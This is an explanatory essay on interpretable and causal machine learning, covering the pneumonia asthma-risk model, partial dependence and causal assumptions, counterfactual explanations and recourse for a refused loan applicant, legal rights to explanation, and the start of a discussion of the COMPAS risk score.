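The rule about asthma came from the less accurate rule learner. The researchers asked the project's doctors about it, and Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Doctors then treat them as high-risk and often send them straight to intensive care. This care worked so well that asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other pneumonia patients.

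The team decided not to use the network on patients. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar errors that nobody had found. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might then recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. Its weight for asthma was also negative, but they could see the weight and change it by hand.

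### The additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset. It describes 14,199 patients by 46 features, and 1,542 of the patients (10.86%) died. The researchers fitted a generalized additive model with an extra kind of term for pairs of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and the left side is its log odds. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two features, which a reader can inspect as a heat map. The training procedure first fits the curves. It then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps the best ten. The finished model has 56 terms (46 curves and ten surfaces). The procedure builds each curve from small decision trees, so the curve can jump where the risk jumps.

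The researchers shift every term so that its average over the training patients is zero. A positive value means a higher risk than average, and anyone can calculate a prediction by adding the terms. A patient with average values on every term starts at log odds of about −2.2, or a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the risk to 14%. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least 1 more, which raises it to about 30% or higher. The pair terms cover cases where the effect of one factor depends on another. Among patients without cancer, the risk rises with age, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest.

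| Model | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.858 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine too many decision trees for anyone to read, yet both scored slightly below the additive models. The comparison leaves out the neural network from the 1990s, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put it at about 0.86, level with the best additive model. Logistic regression was at a disadvantage because doctors had divided continuous features such as age into ranges for it. The additive model lost about 0.01 when it used the same ranges. On these records, using a readable model meant losing little or no accuracy.

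### What doctors could see and change

The additive model also gave asthma a negative term. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues later fitted additive models to the same database in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025). After adjusting for the other recorded features, they found that a history of asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and a history of chest pain by more than 30%. Caruana reported in 2017 that heart disease also lowered the predicted risk. He suspects the same explanation for chest pain and heart disease, since these patients are already under a doctor's care and get help quickly.

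The rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the people who read its rules in the 1990s never learned of these patterns. Reading a short model in full may still leave out many patterns that a more accurate model uses. The additive model was both readable and detailed, and its detail also revealed a quirk in the records. Its curve for heart rate was flat from 40 to 120, and the researchers investigated and found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered normal heart rates as 0.

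Unlike a neural network, this model has a separate term for asthma, and a doctor who distrusts that term can delete it or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the term does not bias the predictions as a whole, because it averages zero.

The team inferred that the network shared the flaw because the rule learner had it. They could have tested this by changing the asthma entry in each record and running the network again. With only 46 features, they could have tested each one this way, though not every combination. The additive model made such a search unnecessary and provided a way to fix the problems they found.

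Caruana advises against removing asthma from the records and retraining the model. Other features that tend to accompany asthma, such as wheezing, could then take on part of its effect, and the error would be harder to see. He recommends keeping the feature and editing its term. But whoever edits it must decide how much asthma should raise the risk, and that number cannot be read from the model.

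### A true pattern that answers a different question

Caruana points out that the asthma term is right for some purposes. An insurer predicting how many of its customers will die under existing care should use it, because asthmatics with pneumonia die less often. But a hospital should not use it to decide whom to send home, because asthmatics sent home would lose the care that the doctors believe keeps them alive.

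In the doctors' explanation, treatment is a mediator, because asthma leads to intensive care, which prevents deaths. If the doctors are right, asthma lowers mortality in this hospital system by changing how doctors treat the patient, though the disease itself can still be harmful. The warning "Correlation Does Not Imply Causation", the heading under which Caruana and colleagues discuss how to read their curves, therefore does not quite fit this case.

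Even a perfect estimate of the effect of asthma would not settle the hospital's decision, because the hospital is considering do(treatment = home), not do(asthma = no). Treatment is not one of the 46 features, so no term in the model describes its effect.

The negative term has two other possible explanations. Asthmatics may do better because they arrive early, while they are less ill, in which case they would keep some of their advantage even if the hospital sent them home. Doctors may also admit asthmatics with pneumonia so mild that they would have sent other patients home. The asthmatics in hospital would then be less ill than the other patients there, in ways that the recorded features may not fully capture. All three explanations predict a negative term, but they imply different risks for an asthmatic patient who is sent home.

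### Patients whom nobody sent home

Recording the treatment may not be enough to solve the problem. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients who differ only in whether they have asthma and where they were treated. The doctors admitted every patient with asthma and chose at random whether to admit each of the others.

| Invented patients | Treated in hospital | Of these, died | Sent home | Of these, died |
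|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 without asthma | 500 | 50 (10%) | 400 | 60 (15%) |
| 100 with asthma | 100 | 5 (5%) | 0 | no data |

A model whose only input is asthma predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatics and about 12% for everyone else. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, it will send home all the asthmatics and nobody else. How many of those asthmatics would then die?

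An additive model with one term for asthma and one for the place of treatment can estimate the effect of sending asthmatics home. Among patients without asthma, going home multiplies the odds of death by 1.59. The model applies the same factor to asthmatics, so their predicted risk rises from 5% to 7.7%, which would mean about three extra deaths. A reader can check every step, but the records contain no evidence that the factor is the same for both groups. If home treatment were so dangerous for asthmatics that 40% of them died, the hospital would have the same 1,000 records, but sending them home would cause 35 extra deaths.

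A neural network would also return a number for an asthmatic at home, but that number would depend on the network's design and training, not on data from such patients. More records collected under the same admission policy would not help. The data lack what statisticians call overlap, which means that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment being compared. Without overlap, the risk is not identifiable unless someone adds an assumption, such as the constant factor in the additive model.

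In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana says that if a hospital gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease, no one can tell from its records what would happen to those patients without the aspirin.

The real pneumonia data had an even larger gap, because it included nobody who had been treated at home, with or without asthma. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) derives its scoring rule from 14,199 patients and describes them all as inpatients. To use a model trained on this data for admissions, a hospital has to assume that patients who do well in hospital would also do well at home. That assumption is plausible for an otherwise healthy 30-year-old, but it fails for patients who do well because of the hospital's care.

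The scoring rule's developers also tested it on 2,287 patients, including some outpatients. This gives some evidence about home treatment, but mainly for the kinds of patients doctors were already willing to send home. Randomly assigning asthmatics to home treatment would provide the missing evidence, but as Caruana and colleagues note, such experiments are usually unethical.

### When a curve shows a causal effect

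Overlap is one of several conditions for reading a model's curve as a causal effect. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, set out the others for the partial dependence plot, a standard way to display what a black-box model does with one feature. To draw the plot for asthma, an analyst enters "asthma" in every patient's record, runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs. She then enters "no asthma" in every record and does the same. If g is the model, x_S the value of the chosen feature and X_C all the other features, the plot shows

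g_S(x_S) = ∫ g(x_S, x_C) dP(x_C)

The integral is an average over the values that the other features take in the whole population. It resembles a formula that Pearl had published years earlier for computing the effect of an intervention from observational data:

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = ∫ E[Y | X_S = x_S, X_C = x_C] dP(x_C)

A well-trained model's output g usually approximates the expected outcome for patients with the given features, which is the quantity inside Pearl's integral. The two formulas then agree, and the partial dependence plot shows a causal effect if the other features meet Pearl's back-door condition.

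1. None of the other features is an effect of the chosen feature, whether direct or indirect.
2. The other features block every back-door path, meaning every chain of causal arrows between the chosen feature and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the chosen feature.

A back-door path usually runs through a common cause, and adjusting for that cause blocks it. But adjusting for a common effect of two variables can open a path that was closed, so adding features is not always safer.

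In the invented drug records discussed earlier, the model that used both age and the drug meets the condition. Its plot shows recovery rates of 70% with the drug and 60% without it, which are the correct rates under intervention.

The pneumonia model fails the first part of the condition for asthma, because its other features include wheezing and blood oxygen, both of which asthma can affect. The problem is worse for age, which can affect almost every other feature. The second part is also doubtful, because the records omit many things that influence both a person's health history and their chance of survival. If both parts held, the plot would show the total effect of asthma under existing care, which could still be a reduction in risk.

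In the invented hospital records, place of treatment meets the back-door condition, with asthma as the only other feature. The plot's value for hospital treatment is 9.5%. The records include no asthmatics treated at home, so the value for home treatment depends on the risk assumed for them. It is about 14.3% if their risk is 7.7%, and 17.5% if their risk is 40%. A correct causal diagram cannot remove this uncertainty, because Pearl's formula requires an expected outcome for this missing group.

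In an additive model, a feature's partial dependence plot is that feature's curve, shifted up or down by a constant. The pneumonia model is additive in log odds, so its curves show the risk score rather than a probability. To estimate a probability under intervention, an analyst must convert each patient's score into a probability before averaging. Apart from this conversion, interpreting a transparent model's curve causally requires the same assumptions as interpreting a black-box model's plot causally.

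Black-box models can therefore help answer causal questions too. Zhao and Hastie trained three of them on data from 506 areas around Boston to see how air pollution affects house prices. They assumed that pollution does not cause any of the other features, such as crime and distance from the centre, and that these features block every back-door path between pollution and price. Their plots suggested that pollution hardly affects prices until it reaches a fairly high level, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie call their assumptions subjective and leave open whether the drop is causal.

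Even a readable equation may predict a cause from its effect. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who fits a linear equation that uses students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied. The equation may predict well, but adding points to a student's grade will not change how long she studied.

Transparency still helps in one respect. A partial dependence plot of a black box shows an average, so a feature that raises the predicted risk for half the patients and lowers it for the other half can appear to have no effect. In a model without pair terms, each feature's curve applies equally to every patient, so the curve cannot average out such a reversal. But the model will be wrong if the feature's real effect does reverse between patients.

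### Do readable models help people catch mistakes?

The pneumonia case suggests that people who can read a model will notice its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features or eight. In the main comparisons, every group saw the same description and prediction for each apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

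In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. Everyone then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

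In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. The researchers suspected that the displayed weights had distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they added a message to some screens pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who did not. With it, both groups corrected the model more, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. This fits the researchers' suspicion, though the message may simply have drawn everyone's attention to the layout.

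These participants were not experts, and they worked with one kind of model on one task. They had to spot a bad prediction in a single case, whereas the pneumonia doctors examined a whole model before anyone used it and asked whether each part made medical sense. The researchers did the same kind of work as the doctors when they designed the experiment. They read the model's weights, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and made up an apartment to exploit this.

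The evidence therefore supports inspecting readable models before deployment more strongly than it supports showing their workings beside every prediction. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that many doctors do not want to look at the model once it is in use, and prefer something like a traffic light. If so, asking doctors to make their own estimate first, or warning them that a patient is unusual, may protect against errors better than showing them a set of curves.

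### Finding flawed treatment thresholds

Lengerich and colleagues use effects like the one found for asthma to study medical practice. If treatment can change the shape of a risk curve, then an unexpected shape may show where doctors begin to treat. Doctors often act when a measurement crosses a round number. The researchers fitted additive models to the old pneumonia data and to three versions of MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records that covers about three decades at one hospital. They then used statistical tests to search each curve for sudden jumps and for places where the risk falls as the patient's condition gets worse.

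Creatinine provides the clearest example. A high level of it in the blood indicates poor kidney function. In the most recent records, the risk of death peaks near 3.5 mg/dL, a cut-off in standard risk scores, and falls at higher levels. Doctors use continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, more often over the same range. Similarly, patients with sodium levels above 155 mEq/L die less often than patients at 145, even though the higher level is more dangerous in itself. Doctors give more fluids to patients with very high sodium. The researchers suggest that patients with moderately abnormal values might also benefit from the treatments that the most extreme cases receive.

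The treatment records make this explanation more credible than the curves alone do, but they do not show that earlier treatment would help. Patients with very high creatinine may include people on long-term dialysis, whose condition is stable and who differ from patients with newly failing kidneys. A sharp jump at a cut-off is better evidence, because patients just above and just below it are otherwise much alike, so a difference in deaths probably comes from the treatment. But such a jump is weak evidence about patients far from the cut-off, where overlap may again be missing. The curves are most useful for choosing which treatment rules to test in a trial.

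The method also shows roughly how care has changed over time. In the oldest MIMIC records, the risk rises steeply as blood urea nitrogen, another measure of kidney function, increases from 20 to 35 mg/dL. In the newer records, this rise has mostly disappeared, which the researchers attribute to better treatment. The dip in risk at very high sodium levels appears in all three versions, and the fall in risk at high creatinine levels has grown stronger. A new model trained on recent records could therefore repeat the asthma mistake with other features.

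### Transparent models built on a causal graph

In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) proposes including causal assumptions from the start, rather than editing suspicious terms after a model has learned the wrong pattern. An expert draws a graph of which variables cause which. The analyst then fits a separate readable model for each variable that has causes in the graph, using only its direct causes as inputs. To answer a what-if question, the analyst sets one variable to a new value and recalculates each variable that depends on it, through to the outcome.

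Zapata Gonzalez tested the proposal on simulated data from a factory, where the size of a production batch affects both the number of workers and the energy used. Batch size is therefore a confounder, and the number of workers has no effect on energy. An ordinary additive model predicted energy well on new data from the same process, with an average error of 259 units. He then used both kinds of model to predict energy use if every batch had a size of 300. The ordinary model's error rose to 16,522, because its term for the number of workers included much of the effect of batch size. The additive models that followed the graph had an error of 173 on the new data and 656 when batch size was fixed at 300.

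The results on four benchmark datasets were much weaker. Every method did better on what-if questions with the graph than without it, but the typical error was still between 104% and 109% of the size of the true values, which is worse than the 100% error from always answering zero. The models also had the correct graph in all these tests. Zapata Gonzalez calls this an important limitation, since nobody can be certain in practice that their graph is correct, and he did not test what happens when part of it is wrong.

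For pneumonia, an expert could draw a graph with arrows from asthma to treatment and from both of these to death. The graph would show that the asthma term in the original model includes the effect of treatment, and that a hospital planning to send patients home needs to change the treatment variable instead. But an additive equation for death fitted to the invented records would still give the same 7.7% risk for an asthmatic at home, because the records include no asthmatics whom the hospital sent home, and even a correct graph does not add any.

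## A refused loan: what would have to change?

The pneumonia model had no feature for the place of treatment, so nobody could read from it what sending a patient home would do. A loan applicant usually asks about features that the lender's model does contain, such as her salary and savings. She wants to know why the lender refused her and what to change before she applies again. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves a loan when

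salary + 5 × balance ≥ 225,000

Her score is 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 short. Anyone can follow this rule, but the applicant cannot learn from it how large a raise she needs.

### Two answers from the lender's formula

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that people who receive an automated decision should also receive a counterfactual explanation. Their method for finding one resembles training in reverse. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the model's parameters, whereas this search keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the applicant's features. For an applicant x and a desired output y′, it looks for the altered applicant x′ that solves

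min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output y′, and d penalises distance from the real applicant. The procedure raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

If only one feature may change, the refused applicant has two possible explanations. The lender would have approved her if her salary had been $100,000, or if her balance had been $30,000. Which explanation is nearer depends on the distance measure d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread among applicants and adding up the results. The balance explanation is then nearer, unless salaries vary more than five times as much as balances. Minimizing this distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps explanations short. Minimizing plain squared distance would change both features here,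 to a salary of $75,962 and a balance of $29,808.

A poor choice of distance can produce nonsensical explanations. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, one student needed an earlier grade average of −1.6 and another 8.4. With the distance they recommend, the grade averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed, along with race for the black students.

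By definition, these explanations hold every other feature constant. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they use no causal model and treat the features as independent. They argue partly that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and partly that the explanations have uses that do not need one. For example, an applicant who learns that a balance of $30,000 would have been enough may realise that she had $30,000 and that the lender recorded the wrong figure. But Wachter and colleagues also want explanations to tell people how to get a better result in future, and for that purpose we cannot simply assume that the other features will stay the same.

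### What a raise does to the balance

Karimi and colleagues suppose that people who are looking for a home save 30% of their salary:

balance = 0.3 × salary + U

U stands for everything else that affects the balance, such as an inheritance or an expensive illness. With this equation and the lender's rule, we can compute a counterfactual for the applicant in the three steps introduced earlier.

1. Abduction: 30% of $75,000 is $22,500, and she has $25,000, so her U is $2,500.
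2. Action: set her salary to $85,000.
3. Prediction: her balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and her score becomes 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000.

Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 point to the score directly and another 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points through the balance, for a total effect of 2.5 points. The lender's formula includes only the direct effect. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, rather than the $25,000 given in the counterfactual explanation.

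The explanation is still true of someone who earns $100,000 and has saved none of the additional pay. As advice, it overstates the raise needed, because an applicant who got that raise would have a balance of $32,500 and a score of 262,500.

Karimi and colleagues therefore replace the search for the nearest features with a search for the cheapest actions:

minimise cost(A), subject to the decision changing once A has had all its effects

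Here A is a set of interventions, such as do(salary = 85,000), and every feature the applicant does not set herself follows its own equation. They also prove that, whatever the equations, an applicant who makes the changes named in an ordinary counterfactual explanation is sure to end up with the features it describes only if those changes affect no other feature. In this example, "raise your balance to $30,000" is reliable advice because balance affects nothing else, while "raise your salary to $100,000" is unreliable because salary does affect another feature.

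Whether a $10,000 raise is easier to obtain than $5,000 of savings depends on the applicant's circumstances, and somebody has to supply that information as the cost. The equation also ignores time. If she saves 30% of the raise, she needs a year to accumulate the extra $3,000, so the lender will refuse her again if she reapplies the day after her promotion.

### Weights and SHAP values are not effects of acting

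Researchers make a similar mistake when they read each coefficient in a regression as that variable's total effect. Epidemiologists call this the "Table 2 fallacy", because papers often list the coefficients of all their variables in the second table. A regression coefficient is estimated by comparing cases that are alike on all the other variables in the equation. If one of those variables is a mediator, the coefficient leaves out the part of the effect that runs through it. In the loan rule, 5 is the total effect of balance, while 1 is only the direct effect of salary.

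Suppose salaries have a standard deviation of $20,000 and U varies independently of salary, with a standard deviation of $8,000. A regression of the score on salary alone, which leaves out the mediator, gives the correct total effect of 2.5. A regression on balance alone gives 6.2 instead of 5, because people with higher balances also tend to earn more. To estimate both total effects, an analyst needs two different regressions and has to know which feature affects the other before choosing them.

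SHAP values have the same limitation and others of their own. Suppose the average applicant earns $90,000 and has $27,000 in the bank, which gives a score of exactly 225,000. For a linear model, the interventional SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the applicant's difference from the average. Salary gets −15,000 and balance gets 5 × (−2,000) = −10,000. Together they account for her shortfall of 25,000.

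The observational version also counts what one feature implies about the other. If salary and U follow normal distributions with the spreads given above, salary gets −25,050 and balance gets +50. Balance contributes −12,400 points when it is added first, partly because a low balance suggests a low salary. It contributes +12,500 when it is added after salary, because she has $2,500 more than people on her salary typically have. The average of these two contributions is the +50.

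| | Salary | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP value | −15,000 | −10,000 |
| Observational SHAP value | −25,050 | +50 |
| Gain in score if she raises this feature to the average | +37,500 | +10,000 |

Only the interventional value for balance matches the effect of acting, because balance affects no other feature. The interventional value for salary correctly describes what happens when someone edits the salary field on the form, which was the question Janzing and colleagues had in mind. But the applicant cannot edit the form, so she has to change her actual salary, which will also change her savings.

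SHAP values also depend on the comparison group. If the average applicant earned $60,000 and had $18,000 saved, the interventional values would be +15,000 for salary and +35,000 for balance. The lender would then tell a refused applicant that both features had helped her, even though her finances and the raise she needs would be the same as before.

### When following the explanation fails

In the loan example, following the explanation works, but it requires more change than necessary. Karimi and colleagues also describe a case in which following one may not work at all. An agricultural team wants a higher yield from its rice paddy and can mainly choose the location. A counterfactual explanation recommends higher ground, but the temperature falls by about 1 °C for every 100 metres of altitude, so the predicted yield may stay the same. With invented numbers, suppose the model adds 2 points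 for every 100 metres and 2 points for every degree. The explanation then implies a gain of 6 points from moving up 300 metres, but the 3 °C drop cancels that gain unless the team also heats the field.

Correct advice therefore requires an equation for how each feature responds to the others, which the lender doesn't have in practice. The 30% savings rate is an assumption, and the size of the raise depends heavily on it.

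| Share of a raise that she saves | Total effect of one dollar of salary | Raise needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | $25,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 | $16,667 |
| 30% | 2.5 | $10,000 |
| 50% | 3.5 | $7,143 |

The lender's records show how savings balances differ between people with different salaries. That comparison gives the effect of a raise on the balance only if salary and balance have no hidden common cause. Wealthy parents, for example, might help their children get well-paid jobs and also add to their savings. The lender would then overestimate how much a raise adds to the balance and recommend raises that are too small.

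The lender can add a safety margin to its advice. Suppose its estimate of the applicant's savings rate is normally distributed, with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A raise of $10,000 then has a 50% chance of securing the loan. If the lender instead requires the expected score to clear the threshold by two standard deviations, it will recommend a raise of $16,667, which succeeds about 98% of the time but is more than most applicants would need.

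Another response is to estimate an average effect instead of predicting what would happen to the individual. If the lender knows which features affect which, and there are no hidden common causes, it can estimate how a raise changes balances on average among applicants like her, without assuming the exact form of the equations. But she may differ from the average, for example by spending every raise. Even perfect experiments would not settle her case, for the same reason as in the drug example.

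Advice also concerns the future, whereas a counterfactual explanation concerns a decision already made. Karimi and colleagues use counterfactuals as forecasts, assuming that the equations stay the same, but her U has to stay the same too. If the extra $2,500 was a gift that she has since spent, a salary of $85,000 will give her a score of only 212,500. The lender can also change the rule, as Wachter and colleagues recognise when they limit such advice to the current model. If the lender raises the threshold before she reapplies, she will not get the loan even if her finances turn out as predicted.

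### Approval without better repayment

The applicant could more quickly borrow $5,000 from her brother, deposit it, apply for the loan and pay him back the next day. Her balance on the form would be $30,000, so the lender would approve her. The intervention do(balance = 30,000) would have its full effect on the model's output, but would it make her more likely to repay?

Whether raising the applicant's balance would make her more likely to repay depends on why balance predicted repayment. Suppose that careful budgeting leads people both to save more and to repay their loans. Budgeting is then a confounder, and a deposit borrowed from her brother would not improve her ability to repay. If he charges interest, it would make repayment slightly harder. A higher salary would probably raise both her score and her chance of repaying. The lender's formula and the savings equation are enough to predict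 how an action would affect her score, but predicting its effect on repayment also requires a causal model of repayment.

Wachter and colleagues list such manipulation among the reasons lenders give for keeping their models secret. Publishing the advice can also make it obsolete. Once enough applicants borrow their deposits, a high balance no longer indicates careful budgeting, and a lender that retrains its model will give balance less weight. Applicants who spent a year saving $5,000 may then earn fewer points than the lender promised. A lender could limit its advice to actions that improve repayment, but it would have to find out which actions do.

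### Many true explanations for one refusal

Every combination on the line salary + 5 × balance = 225,000 gives another true explanation. The lender would have approved the applicant with a salary of $80,000 and a balance of $29,000, or with a salary of $50,000 and a balance of $35,000. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different explanations and considering what each person can change. They leave open which distance to use, and note that philosophers have long disagreed about how to measure the distance between possible worlds.

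Whoever selects the explanation therefore has some control over what the applicant learns. Suppose another applicant earns $100,000 and has $25,000 saved, but the lender deducts 25,000 points because of her postcode, leaving her with a score of 200,000. The lender could truthfully tell her "If your balance had been $30,000, we would have approved you" or "If you had lived elsewhere, we would have approved you". A lender that prefers not to discuss postcodes can give only the first explanation. Wachter and colleagues make this point about legally protected features such as race. An explanation that changes someone's race shows that the model's output depended on it, but an explanation that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race did not matter.

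Offering more explanations reduces this problem but gives the applicant more to read. It also does not tell her which changes would work in practice, because each explanation still assumes that the other features stay fixed.

### Do people take explanations as facts about the world?

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people confuse what changes a prediction with what changes the thing predicted. They asked 93 people recruited online to advise a friend called Tom who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise salary. Others look irrelevant, such as owning an office plant, or are more likely to result from a high salary, such as renting a penthouse.

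One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. For each factor, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with it to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary.

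People who saw the explanations recommended most factors more strongly than either of the other groups did. The exceptions were an advanced degree and the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already recommended without any explanation. Seeing the explanations did not significantly change how well people thought the factors predicted salary, compared with seeing only the prediction. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations affected beliefs about causes rather than about prediction. With about 30 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence by itself, but a second experiment with 271 people gave the same result.

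In the second experiment, half the participants also read a note saying that correlation does not imply causation. For the groups that saw an AI system, the note explained that such systems learn correlations. Among people who saw explanations, those who read the note recommended the factors less strongly, at about the same level as people who had seen only the prediction. The note made no significant difference in the other groups.

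The effect was small. In Tešić and Hahn's first experiment, differences between groups accounted for about 3% of the variation in the ratings (η² = 0.03). The explanations were invented for the experiment, and each concerned a single factor. Tešić and Hahn did not test areas where people know less about the real causes, but they expect the effect to be at least as large there. Credit scoring is probably one such area, since far fewer people know how a credit score works than have firm views about office plants and salaries.

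A loan applicant is also in a different position from Tom. The system only predicted Tom's salary, so an office plant could change the prediction without raising his pay. A lender uses its model to help make the decision, and a higher balance would have led to approval. The note from the experiment would mislead the applicant if she took it to mean that her balance did not cause the refusal. She should instead be warned that the explanation assumes nothing else about her changes, and that it describes what the lender rewards, not what makes people repay.

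### What the law asks lenders to explain

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that there is one. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The agency told her little more than that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

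The Court of Justice held that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let them understand which of their personal data the process used. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a description of every step of the process meets this standard. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. That is close to the counterfactual explanations Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

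The Court recognises the right mainly because people need an explanation to contest a decision. For this purpose, it makes sense to ask how the model's inputs affected its output. An applicant who believes the lender recorded the wrong balance does not need a theory of how salaries affect savings. But she cannot run the model to check what the lender tells her, and the lender may say that the details are a trade secret. In that case, the lender must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much she may see.

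Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a separate right to people affected by decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of certain high-risk AI systems. These include systems that assess creditworthiness, as the trade federation Leaseurope notes. In the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, an affected person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the "main elements of the decision taken". The system's role depends on what happened after the model produced its score, including whether the score led the bank to refuse or the loan officer would have refused anyway. Rerunning the model cannot show which, because the loan officer is not part of it.

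It is unclear when Article 86 begins to apply to lenders. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that an amending law has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the proposal for that law as postponing Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Read literally, that would mean Article 86 has applied since August 2026. However, Chapter III also contains the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. Applicants can rely on it with confidence only from then.

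In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach the required score. If the lender uses a scoring system, one acceptable method under the regulation's official commentary is to cite the factors on which her points fall furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark.

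Suppose the people near the pass mark earn $90,000 and have $27,000 saved on average. The applicant is 15,000 points below them on salary and 10,000 below them on balance, so the lender would list salary first. For a score that adds up points, this is the same calculation as an interventional SHAP value with those people as the comparison group. When used as advice, the ranking has the same weakness, because it ignores the points that a raise adds through savings. The commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so she may not learn what salary would have been enough.

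| Rule | What the applicant can ask for | Type of question |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | How the process used her data to reach the result | How inputs affected the model's output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | What role the system played, and the main elements of the decision | How the model's output affected the organisation's decision |
| US Regulation B | The principal reasons for the refusal | Which inputs lowered the score most, compared with other applicants |

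None of these rules requires a lender to predict what will happen if the applicant acts on what she learns. A lender could comply with all three without telling her that a raise to $85,000 might be enough.

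## A criminal risk score: did race cause it?

Unlike a refused borrower, who can save more and apply again, a defendant whom a risk score marks as likely to reoffend cannot change his age or his record, so he is more likely to ask why he got the score. In the United States, he may well ask whether race had anything to do with it. Moraffah and colleagues give "Was it feature X that caused decision Y?" as an example of a question that traditional methods cannot answer. Anyone can work out how each feature affects the output of a short transparent model, but whether X caused Y still depends on what "caused" means. If X is race, the answer also depends on facts about policing that no such model contains.

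### What is secret about COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that American courts have used in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It turns 137 pieces of information from the defendant's answers and criminal record into a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 5 to 7 count as medium risk and 8 to 10 as high. Experts designed the calculation without machine learning, but COMPAS is still a black box because its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the calculation secret.

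Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the part that Northpointe has documented. For the risk of violent crime, the formula is

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

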